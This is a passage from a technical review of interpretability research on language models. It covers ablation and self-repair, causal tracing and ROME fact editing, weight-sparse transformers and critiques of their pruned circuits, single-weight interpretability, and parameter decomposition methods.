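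So self-repair doesn't have to mean that a model has parts whose purpose is to replace others that fail. Ablation puts a model into states that perhaps no input would produce, and its reactions to them can be accidental. Rushing and Nanda make a similar point about the heads that take over when other heads are removed on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier researchers called them backup heads, but on a wider range of text these heads sometimes copy names even when nothing has been removed.

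Self-repair is one possible reason Llama-3.1 70B could still turn nouns into pronouns without the 154 heads that scored highest for that task. Ablation remains useful because repair is usually incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest, but a small effect from ablating a part is weak evidence that the part does little.

#### The same heads with the opposite effect

Removing one part can reverse what another part does. Faumi (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights. The pruning left intact all 26 attention heads that earlier research had found to handle the Mary and John sentences. But the heads that normally raise the score of the right name now lowered it, and the model chose correctly only 17.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

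The weights of those heads were the same before and after the change. This is unusually direct evidence that a head's own weights don't determine what it contributes to the output. Perplexity would also have been a poor warning. It was 74.6 after this change and 140.1 after Faumi removed heads at random, so the model with the reversed heads looked better by that measure.

### Tracing a fact

Researchers have also tried to work out where a model stores a particular fact, and then to change it by editing the weights there. The best-known attempt is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). Its method for finding facts, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

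1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If restoring one activation brings the answer back, that activation must carry much of the information needed to produce the answer.

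Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered at most 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. They proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when they process the end of its name.

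But tracing measures activations, and a fact could pass through a layer without being stored in that layer's weights. So Meng and colleagues tested their proposal by editing the weights.

### Writing a new fact into a matrix

Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, treats the output matrix of an MLP layer as a kind of lookup table. The list of neuron values $k$ that the layer computes for "Space Needle" serves as a key (unrelated to the keys in attention), and the matrix turns it into a value $Wk$, which the layer adds to the stream. To change the fact, one needs a new matrix that turns this key into a new value $v_*$ and treats other keys much as before. The solution is

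$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

where $k_*$ is the key for the subject and $C$ measures how keys vary in ordinary text, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. Using $C$ keeps the edit away from directions that many other keys share. If we leave it out, a small example looks like this, with $k_* = (1, 1)$ and $v_* = (5, 1)$:

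$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}3&2\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The old matrix turns $(1, 1)$ into $(3, 3)$ and the new one turns it into $(5, 1)$, as intended. Both turn $(1, -1)$, which is at right angles to $k_*$, into $(1, -3)$. The added matrix has rank one, like a single term of an SVD, but it changes all four entries.

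Meng and colleagues compute the key by averaging the neuron values over several short texts that end with the subject's name. They find the value by searching for a list of numbers that, when the layer outputs it, makes the model predict the new answer while keeping its other predictions about the subject much the same.

After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to produce false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", the new answer was more likely than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% with rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the model still preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the original prompts, but only 40.4% on similar subjects.

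These edits are impressive, but they change something narrower than a fact in the everyday sense, because they work in only one direction. Changing how the model completes a sentence about the Space Needle doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a separate edit.

Meng and colleagues also tried editing different layers. On average, edits to the middle layers carried over best to new wordings, peaking at layer 18, and they took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. But they conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If that is right, being able to write a new fact into a layer doesn't show that the old fact was stored there.

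### Does the best place to edit match the trace?

If most facts trace to the middle layers and most edits work best there, the averages will match even if, for individual facts, the layer a fact traces to is unrelated to the layer where editing it works best. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) therefore compared tracing and editing results fact by fact.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" measured the tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit at each of nine layers, for 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers where the tracing effect is stronger. At layer 6, the layer that ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation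 in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

The 94.7% should be read with care because ROME succeeded at almost every layer, with average scores of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. This leaves little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer, where edits failed. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with rephrased prompts, with GPT-2 XL, and with three other editing methods. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In all these tests, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. The highest figures came from an artificial task in which the researchers added noise to the subject's name, as tracing does, and trained the model to give the right answer anyway.

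Many facts traced to layers well outside the range that editing methods normally change, yet edits within that range still worked. Hase and colleagues think tracing shows where information is present during a run, and that the best place to intervene is a separate question, so they don't conclude that tracing is wrong. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact even though only some do. They find this puzzling because arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, although Meng and colleagues had cited research that found layer order mattered little.

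#### An edit that opens a new route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) offers an explanation of how an edit can work in the wrong place. Suppose an MLP layer has two numbers, $p$ and $q$. The number $p$ is 1 on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and −1 on one about the Colosseum, but nothing later in the model uses it. Raising $q$ would make the model answer "Paris", but $q$ is zero on both prompts.

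If we change the Colosseum prompt's activations to match the Eiffel Tower's along the direction halfway between $p$ and $q$, the values along $p$ and $q$ each increase by 1, from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The model then answers "Paris" because the value along $q$ is now 1. The change has switched on a route that the model wasn't using for either prompt, but a researcher could mistake the result for evidence that this direction stores the landmark's location.

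Makelov and colleagues show that changing activations along one direction in this way is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights. A ROME edit can therefore succeed even if the matrix didn't hold the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues found. Makelov and colleagues don't reject the technique altogether. In the Mary and John task, they also found a direction that does carry information about the names' positions, and they confirmed this with further experiments on how the model uses that direction.

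### Are successful edits evidence of location at all?

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested how well edits work at randomly chosen places. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones, and made the model more truthful by adding a fixed list of numbers to their outputs. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, editing those 16 heads worked much better than editing random sets of 16. On the usual reasoning, this is good evidence that the chosen heads play a special role in truthfulness.

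But the earlier method calculates its edits from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads, which could favour those heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set. With these edits, changing only the chosen heads worked about as well as training the output matrices of every head in the model, and in many cases changing a random set did too. They then edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits worked just as well, although none of the five heads was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

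Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one behaviour in one model, and truthfulness may be unusually easy to shift from many places. But one clear counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit can't show where a behaviour is encoded unless researchers also know how well an equally good edit works elsewhere. The chosen heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still differ from the others in some way.

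Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, made such a comparison for facts and found that location can matter. But they agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing, because training only the parts chosen by causal tracing and similar methods was often no better than training the whole model. They suspected that these methods favour the parts that turn a fact into an answer, so editing those parts would leave the fact itself in place.

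So they looked for the layers that supply the fact. For a set of athletes, they trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the activations at each layer, and noted where accuracy rose quickly. They then trained only the MLP layers in that range, so that the model would name a different sport. They repeated this in three models with seven to nine billion parameters, and compared the results with edits to equally large sets of parts chosen by tracing or at random.

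Guo and colleagues also used harder tests than repeating the original question. They asked about the same facts in multiple-choice form, and they retrained the edited model on half of the old facts to see whether the other half came back, as it would if the edit had only hidden them. Edits to the layers that supply the fact generally did better on both tests, and classifiers trained on the edited model's activations more often found the new answer. These results are better evidence of where a fact is located than a changed answer is, because an edit that merely overrides the fact in a later layer should fail these tests. But the evidence applies to groups of whole MLP layers, and finding those layers required the model's activations.

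## Can models be trained so that single weights make sense?

Most models that researchers try to read were trained only to predict well, but training can also be changed to make the weights easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. They call these models weight-sparse, and call ordinary models, in which nearly every weight is nonzero, dense.

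A neuron in a dense model connects to every number in the residual stream. If it has only a few connections, the model has less room to spread one concept over many numbers. Sparsity also removes some of the freedom to rotate the stream, which makes single weights hard to read. A rotation of 45 degrees, for example, turns the matrix on the left into the one on the right:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1.41&-1.41\\0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

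A model limited to two nonzero weights in this matrix can't use the right-hand version, so the individual numbers in its stream are more likely to mean something by themselves.

### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later step made it large enough. They started with a dense model and gradually lowered the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end. They also limited the activations to about a quarter nonzero in most places in the model.

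One part that stayed dense is a full grid of scores for which token follows which, like the grid that makes up a transformer with no layers. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. Because the grid stores common pairs, the sparse weights don't have to store them. The grid doesn't need to be sparse because its meaning is already plain.

To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they pruned the model to find the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They pruned the model by removing nodes, each of which is one neuron, one number in a head's queries, keys or values, or one number that a layer reads from or writes to the stream. The pruning algorithm learns which nodes to keep by balancing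 the loss on the task against the number of nodes, and holds the rest at their average values over the training text.

At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged the model's performance on the task.

### One circuit, weight by weight

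A Python string has to close with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. One model's circuit for choosing the closing quote has 12 nodes and nine weights. Gao and colleagues call each value in the stream a channel, and they number the channels and neurons.

| Weights | From | To | What the weights do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Channel 207 | Neuron 863 | Tell the neuron about an opening double quote |
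| 1 | Channel 205 | Neuron 2790 | Tell the neuron about an opening single quote |
| 2 | Both neurons | Channel 985 | Make it positive after either kind of quote |
| 2 | Both neurons | Channel 460 | Make it positive after a double quote and negative after a single one |
| 1 | Channel 985 | A key in layer 10 | Make the opening quote easy for the head to find |
| 1 | Channel 460 | A value in the same head | Give the head the type of quote to copy |
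| 1 | That value | Channel 83 | Write the type at the current position |

The head's query is the same positive number at the end of every string, so only the keys determine where it attends. In `print("hello`, the key is large at the opening quote and close to zero elsewhere, so the head attends almost entirely to that quote. It then writes a positive number to channel 83, which raises the score of the double quote. If the string opens with a single quote, the number is negative and the single quote scores higher.

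Nobody could have worked this out from just one of the nine weights. For example, the weight from channel 460 to the head's value makes sense only if you know what channel 460 holds and where the head attends. But nine weights are few enough to follow them all, which is rarely possible in a dense model.

The neurons and the head's key and value have 32 other connections to the rest of the model, which this circuit doesn't use. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the circuit without data from the task, because there are only 41 connections to check. They also checked whether the nodes mean the same thing in all kinds of code. Channel 83 does, since the head makes it positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this example for its clarity, though, and say other nodes have more than one meaning.

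#### A prediction about the full model

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This is a poor way to count because the average for two open brackets falls from 0.2 among ten tokens to 0.05 among 40.

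Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would forget the second bracket in a long nested list, and it did. They also correctly predicted that a stray "[" in an earlier comment would make it close a simple list with two brackets. The first test used the full model, so the model's mistake can't be a side effect of pruning. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists. The successful predictions are much better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size, because someone who had misunderstood the model would be unlikely to guess such odd errors.

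The bracket circuit is harder to isolate than the quote circuit. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and parts that the simplified account leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without data from the task. Both circuits were among the simplest they found, and each took a researcher about a day to understand.

### What sparsity costs

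Making a model of a given size sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, because there are more places to put those weights. To compare sizes, Gao and colleagues used models with between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, far fewer than GPT-2 has, and they had trouble keeping larger models interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of the field, still described going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

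The other obstacle is that a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for multiplying blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but they don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They hope to build interpretable models about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020, and look for the same kinds of circuit in larger dense models.

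They have also tried to link a sparse model to a dense one by training the sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the quote type in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other type of quote. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary. As with edits to a direction in the stream, a successful change doesn't show that the dense model normally uses the same route.

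### Circuits the full model doesn't use

The comparison of circuit sizes depends on the pruning algorithm finding circuits that the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments and found reasons to doubt that it does. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. In two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, as Gao and colleagues had reported. In the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits were readable, but four tests suggested that they misrepresent the full models.

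For the first test, Drori made up a task that no model would have learned. After a sentence like "when leo went to the woods," the next word had to be "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a probability of roughly 95%. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed only about ten nodes, but 30 is still few enough that a researcher might believe the model had learned the circuit.

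The second problem is that a circuit can leave out an important attention step. One circuit for the "he" or "she" task uses a single attention head. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the circuit, it attends equally to every token because none of its queries or keys are included. The circuit still gets the right answer because the only value nodes left respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Drori says the full model couldn't have worked this way.

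Third, a node can mean something different when the rest of the model is removed. In a circuit for the punctuation task, one number that an MLP layer writes is negative for questions and roughly zero for other sentences, and the circuit uses it to predict question marks. In the full model, the same number at the end of a sentence doesn't distinguish questions from other sentences, so it would be wrong to call it a question detector there.

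The last test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". Drori pruned the model on sentences with one male and one female name. On those sentences, a model can get the right answer by using the first name's gender or by using the opposite of the second name's gender. The two rules disagree when both names have the same gender. The full model picked the right word on 81% of these same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs produced a circuit with a low enough loss. Many of those circuits followed the second rule and gave the right word a probability close to zero on the same-gender sentences.

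#### How pruning can mislead

Gao and colleagues knew that their circuits were not fully faithful. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's value with its value on another input. The circuits did much worse on this test than when the researchers fixed those nodes at their average values. They defended using averages by arguing that putting a model into an unusual state should harm its performance far more often than help it.

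That expectation is reasonable for ablations picked at random, but the pruning algorithm searches for the ablations that leave the lowest loss, so it will find the rare ones that help. A commenter on Drori's post similarly argued that in a large network, one can choose which nodes to delete so that their effects cancel in whatever way gives the right answer, and suggested testing a circuit by letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to delete.

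Normalisation makes the problem worse because it magnifies what is left in the stream after a deletion, as it does in self-repair. A circuit that keeps only ten of 100 nodes that push toward the right answer can therefore have almost as much effect as all 100. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger. In one model, they also handled names of the same gender better, but in a smaller model they did worse, which Drori found surprising.

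Another commenter compared pruning to searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal until you find a usable screw, which doesn't prove that you can't learn anything about a screw's purpose from its shape. The commenter was thinking of the lottery ticket hypothesis, and withdrew the comparison when someone pointed out that the hypothesis concerns subnetworks that are trained. But the comparison may still be apt, because Malach and colleagues proved a version of the hypothesis in which pruning a random network is enough. A useful shape is some evidence of purpose in an object that someone made, but it is much weaker evidence if a search could have found the same shape almost anywhere.

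These results weaken some of Gao and colleagues' findings more than others. Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but later wondered whether averages would have been more faithful. Using averages would have produced circuits of about 100 nodes even for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she", though one commenter had generally found that averages give smaller circuits. The explanation of bracket counting is less affected, because it also passed a test on the full model that many of Drori's circuits would have failed. The figure of 16 is more doubtful, because it comes entirely from pruning. Drori recommends checking it again with a better algorithm, and says that the results show a flaw in the pruning and are little evidence about whether sparse training is worthwhile.

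### When does one weight matter?

One way around these problems is to leave the model whole and remove a single weight at a time. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did this in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), testing randomly chosen nonzero weights over a broad sample of text instead of on one task. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, quote their goal, which is to write a short program that correctly predicts when a weight matters. A language model writes the programs:

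1. The researchers set the weight to zero and measure the KL divergence between the old and new predictions at every position in the text.
2. They take the positions that account for 90% of the total change and show them to the language model.
3. The language model writes a rule, in the form of a short Python function, that should be true where the weight matters and false elsewhere. It usually gets 100 attempts.
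4. The researchers score every rule and keep the best one.

Scoring a rule requires running the model with the weight switched on in some places and off in others. Write $L_{\text{on}}$ for the loss with the weight in place everywhere and $L_{\text{off}}$ for the loss without it. Let $L_{\text{rule}}$ be the loss when the weight is present only where the rule is true, and $L_{\text{rest}}$ the loss when it is present only where the rule is false. Then

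$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{rule}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{on}}}, \qquad \text{inverse} = \frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{rest}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{on}}}$$

Recovery is the share of the weight's effect that the rule captures, and inverse is the share that it misses. A rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75.

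Suppose the loss is 2.3400 with the weight and 2.3410 without it. If restoring the weight where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.0009/0.0010 = 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3409, the inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.9, so the weight passes.

A rule is allowed to be true at no more than half of all positions, because a rule that was always true would recover the whole effect without explaining any of it. A random rule that is true at 40% of positions would recover about 40% of the effect and score about 0.4.

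One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current token is "import" or "from", and this rule has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. A rule about the word "as", for a weight in one of Drori's sparse models, has a recovery of 122% and an inverse of −22%. These values mean that the weight helps at "as" and does a little harm elsewhere, so switching it on only at "as" would improve the model. Like many connections in Anthropic's tiny language model, this weight both helps and harms, and here a short rule separates the two. A rule about "would" and "could" for another weight fails, with a recovery of only 27%.

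#### How many weights pass?

Picking the best of 100 rules favours lucky ones, so the researchers scored each winner again on text the language model had not seen. They also did this on ten separate slices of text to see how much the score varied between them. To pass their stricter, "robust" test, a weight has to reach the threshold and also score reliably better than an uninterpretable weight would, and not only on one favourable slice.

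| Model | Training text | Pass one check on new text | Pass the robust test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | Python code | 35% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | Simple stories | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | Simple stories | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | Varied text | 5% | 0.4% |

All the percentages are shares of nonzero weights. The first set of figures matches the ranges in the conference abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. The abstract of a later version gives 12–31% as the share of weights in sparse models that have a short description. That range matches neither column, and the abstract doesn't specify the measure. The robust rates are the safest to quote because they depend least on luck.

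Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, since they learned from the same text. The sparse model has about twice the dense model's share of interpretable weights on a single check, and more than six times its share on the robust test. Repeating the measurement on different slices of text shows why the gap widens. About 85–90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models reflects lasting differences between weights, compared with only 47% in Pythia, where the rest depends on which text the researchers used.

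Some of this gap may come from how hard a dense model's weights are to measure. In three examples, removing a weight changed the loss by 0.00042 in Gao and colleagues' model, 0.000061 in Drori's dense model and 0.000033 in Pythia. With effects this small, calculating recovery and inverse means dividing by a number close to zero, so a little noise can change the score a lot. Within the sparse models, too, weights with larger effects were more likely to pass. A low pass rate therefore shows that this method can't reliably find a clear role for a dense model's weights, but it doesn't prove that they have none.

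The rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. Changing that model moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger language models found more rules that worked. The four models being compared stayed in the same order, so the comparison between sparse and dense is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights fail the robust test. Some of them may have a role that the rules can't express, because most rules look at one token and few look beyond two or three neighbours. For example, one weight in a quote-closing circuit stops the model from predicting a closing quote too early. The best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Letting the rule look back up to eight tokens raised the score to 0.83. A rule about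 meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, would still be hard to write as a test on tokens.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the zero weights are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of the weights in a sparse model have an explanation. This is true, but the share of weights with an explanation is a poor measure of how well anyone understands the model. If 99% of a model's weights are zero, then at least 99% count as explained before anyone has looked at what the others do.

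### When, but not what

A weight is "interpretable" here only in the narrow sense that a rule predicts the inputs on which it matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim are clear that the rule doesn't describe what the weight computes on those inputs. The later abstract makes the stronger claim that a description identifies what a weight is used for.

The two-neuron network shows that a rule for when a weight matters can leave out what the weight does. In the version that computes "exclusive or", the output weight −2 matters only when both inputs are 1, so "both inputs are 1" is a perfect rule for it. In the version that computes "or", the corresponding weight is −1, and the same rule is perfect for it. Someone who had only the rules couldn't tell the two networks apart.

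A rule may also describe the weight's surroundings more than the weight itself. If a channel is active only at "import" and "from", any weight that reads from it can have a direct effect only there. This is useful to know, but it may be a fact about the channel that applies to several weights. A weight can also be essential without having a rule. Llama-7B's super weight would almost certainly have no such rule, because removing it damages predictions nearly everywhere, and no rule limited to half the positions could capture three-quarters of the damage.

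Rules for separate weights don't show how the weights combine, either. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the researchers examined the 20 with the strongest effects. Six of these respond to verbs of speech, seven to commas and full stops, and three to words like "thought" and "believed", which lower the neuron's value. This is more informative than the label "speech verb detector", because it shows which similar words the neuron excludes. But calculating the neuron's value on a particular sentence still requires adding up all its inputs. The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure separately, but their combined effect may not be small.

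Passing the test also doesn't show that a rule will hold for unusual inputs, because the new text came from the same sources as the text used to write the rules. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave that question open.

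## Can weights be regrouped into parts that make sense?

Sparse training produces a new model, which is little help to someone who wants to understand a model that already exists. Parameter decomposition instead starts from the trained weights and looks for a better way to divide them. It writes them as a sum of pieces, called parameter components, and tries to find pieces that each do one job. Any set of weights can be split in infinitely many ways, SVD being one, so everything depends on what one requires of the pieces. The researchers who developed these methods have settled on four requirements:

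- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- Each piece is simple.
- On any input, one can remove the other pieces in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.

### A toy network with known parts

The pentagon model, which stores five features in two numbers, shows what the first two requirements do. Its matrix has one column for each feature's direction:

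$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.31&-0.81&-0.81&0.31\\0&0.95&0.59&-0.59&-0.95\end{pmatrix}$$

SVD can split $W$ into only two pieces, such as its two rows, and nearly every feature needs both. We could instead use five pieces, each with one column of $W$ and zeros everywhere else. These also add up to $W$. If only feature 3 is present, the other four pieces multiply zeros, so removing them doesn't change the output. When features are rare, the network therefore needs about one piece for any given input.

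*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested whether a training procedure could find these five pieces. The procedure started with 20 adjustable pieces. Five came to match the columns of $W$ almost exactly, and the other 15 shrank to nearly zero. The procedure also worked with 40 features represented in ten numbers.

They then inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, into the middle of the model. The correct split has two pieces, both needed for nearly every input. A wrong split looks sparser because it has one piece for each of the five feature directions and uses only the one that matches the current input. Those five pieces add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, so this split also needs filler equal to −1.5 times the identity to bring the total back to the identity. If we remove only the filler, every feature comes out at 2.5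 times its correct strength. The fourth requirement rules this split out, and the procedure found the correct one.

### From gradients to random removal

The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition, appeared in January 2025. Each of its components was as large as the whole network. For every input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output, kept the few that contributed most, and trained those to reproduce the network's output. It also pushed components towards low rank, which Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* explains as a stand-in for a short description.

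This worked on three toy models but was hard to use. A hundred components took a hundred times the network's memory, and someone had to choose in advance how many components each input should use. Gradients can also be a poor guide to the effect of removing a part. In the pentagon model, the components were about 10% too small.

The stochastic method of June 2025 dealt with these problems. Each piece is a rank-one part of a single matrix, so it consists of one read direction and one write direction. Small learned functions predict how much of each piece can be removed on a given input without changing the model's output, and training tests these predictions by removing random amounts. Pieces that work together can be grouped afterwards.

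Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adapted this to transformers, where a word's importance depends on the words around it. They recovered the two expected steps of an induction head in a toy model. They also decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play, and found pieces in the first MLP layer that affected the answers. But they warned that when the data use so little of a model, training can write a new, smaller computation into the unused pieces. This computation would reproduce the model's answers without showing how the model produces them.

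### Goodfire's adversarial method

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, addressed that danger with adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and applied it to a whole language model. For each weight matrix, they write

$$W = \Delta + \sum_c u_c v_c^T$$

Every piece reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. As in the pentagon model, there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and their directions need not be at right angles. $\Delta$ is the original matrix minus the sum of the pieces, so the pieces and $\Delta$ always add up to exactly the original matrix.

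A second network, the importance function, takes in the model's activations and gives each piece a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every position in the text. A 1 means the piece has to stay, and a 0 means one can remove it. To check these numbers, the method runs the model with each piece multiplied by a mask $m_c$:

$$W' = m_\Delta \Delta + \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^T, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A piece with an importance of 1 must have a mask of 1, while a piece with an importance of 0 can have any mask from 0 to 1. The leftover $\Delta$ should never be needed, so its mask can also be anything from 0 to 1. If the importances are right, the model's predictions should stay about the same for every permitted set of masks.

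Training adjusts the pieces and the importance function together, while the original model stays fixed. It minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence from the original predictions when the masks are random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same divergence when a search picks the masks that make it as large as possible |
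| Importance | High importances, through the sum of $g_c^p$ for some positive power $p$ |
| Frequency | Pieces that are important on many inputs |
| Leftover | A large $\Delta$ |

The first two losses stop the importance function from dismissing pieces that the model needs. The third stops it from marking everything as important.

The frequency loss is there because a rank-one piece can still combine unrelated jobs. Suppose one piece recognises French and another recognises German, and both write the same "foreign language" direction $u$. Their sum, $u(v_1 + v_2)^T$, also has rank one. If each is important on a different 10% of inputs, the merged piece is important on 20%, and the importance loss is the same whether or not they are merged. The frequency loss grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a piece is important, so it is lower when the two are separate. Bushnaq and colleagues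 aren't confident that this is the best way to measure simplicity.

#### Why the worst combination matters

It is not enough to remove all the unimportant pieces at once and check that the output stays the same. The two-neuron "exclusive or" network shows why. In this example, its input matrix is split into one piece with the weights into neuron A and another with the weights into neuron B, and the inputs are 1, 1.

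| Pieces left in | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A's | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Only B's | 0 | 1 | −2 |

Removing both pieces leaves the output at 0, so by the simple test the network needs neither. But the intact network outputs 0 only because A and twice B cancel, and removing either piece alone stops them from cancelling. Both pieces therefore count as important under the stricter test.

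Random masks would easily reveal the problem in this example, but they can miss it when there are many pieces. Suppose 1,000 pieces judged unimportant each affect a score, half adding 1 and half subtracting 1. Random masks typically shift the total by only about 9, because most of the changes cancel. An adversary who keeps every positive piece and removes every negative one shifts it by 500.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme decomposition that would pass the simple test. For every training input, one could invent a piece that produces the right output and mark it as important only for that input. The result would be a lookup table that someone could build without examining the model. It would fail the stricter requirement, because leaving in some of the other pieces would make the output wrong. The stricter requirement also allows explanations to be combined, so if one set of pieces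 accounts for one input and another set accounts for a second, the model should handle both inputs with the two sets together.

An adversarial test can also be too strict. In the example with 1,000 pieces, the small effects might be harmless interference that always cancels in the real model, and we wouldn't want to call every piece important because of it. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know exactly how much robustness to require, but they suggest that a decomposition should at least withstand the removals people will want to make in practice.

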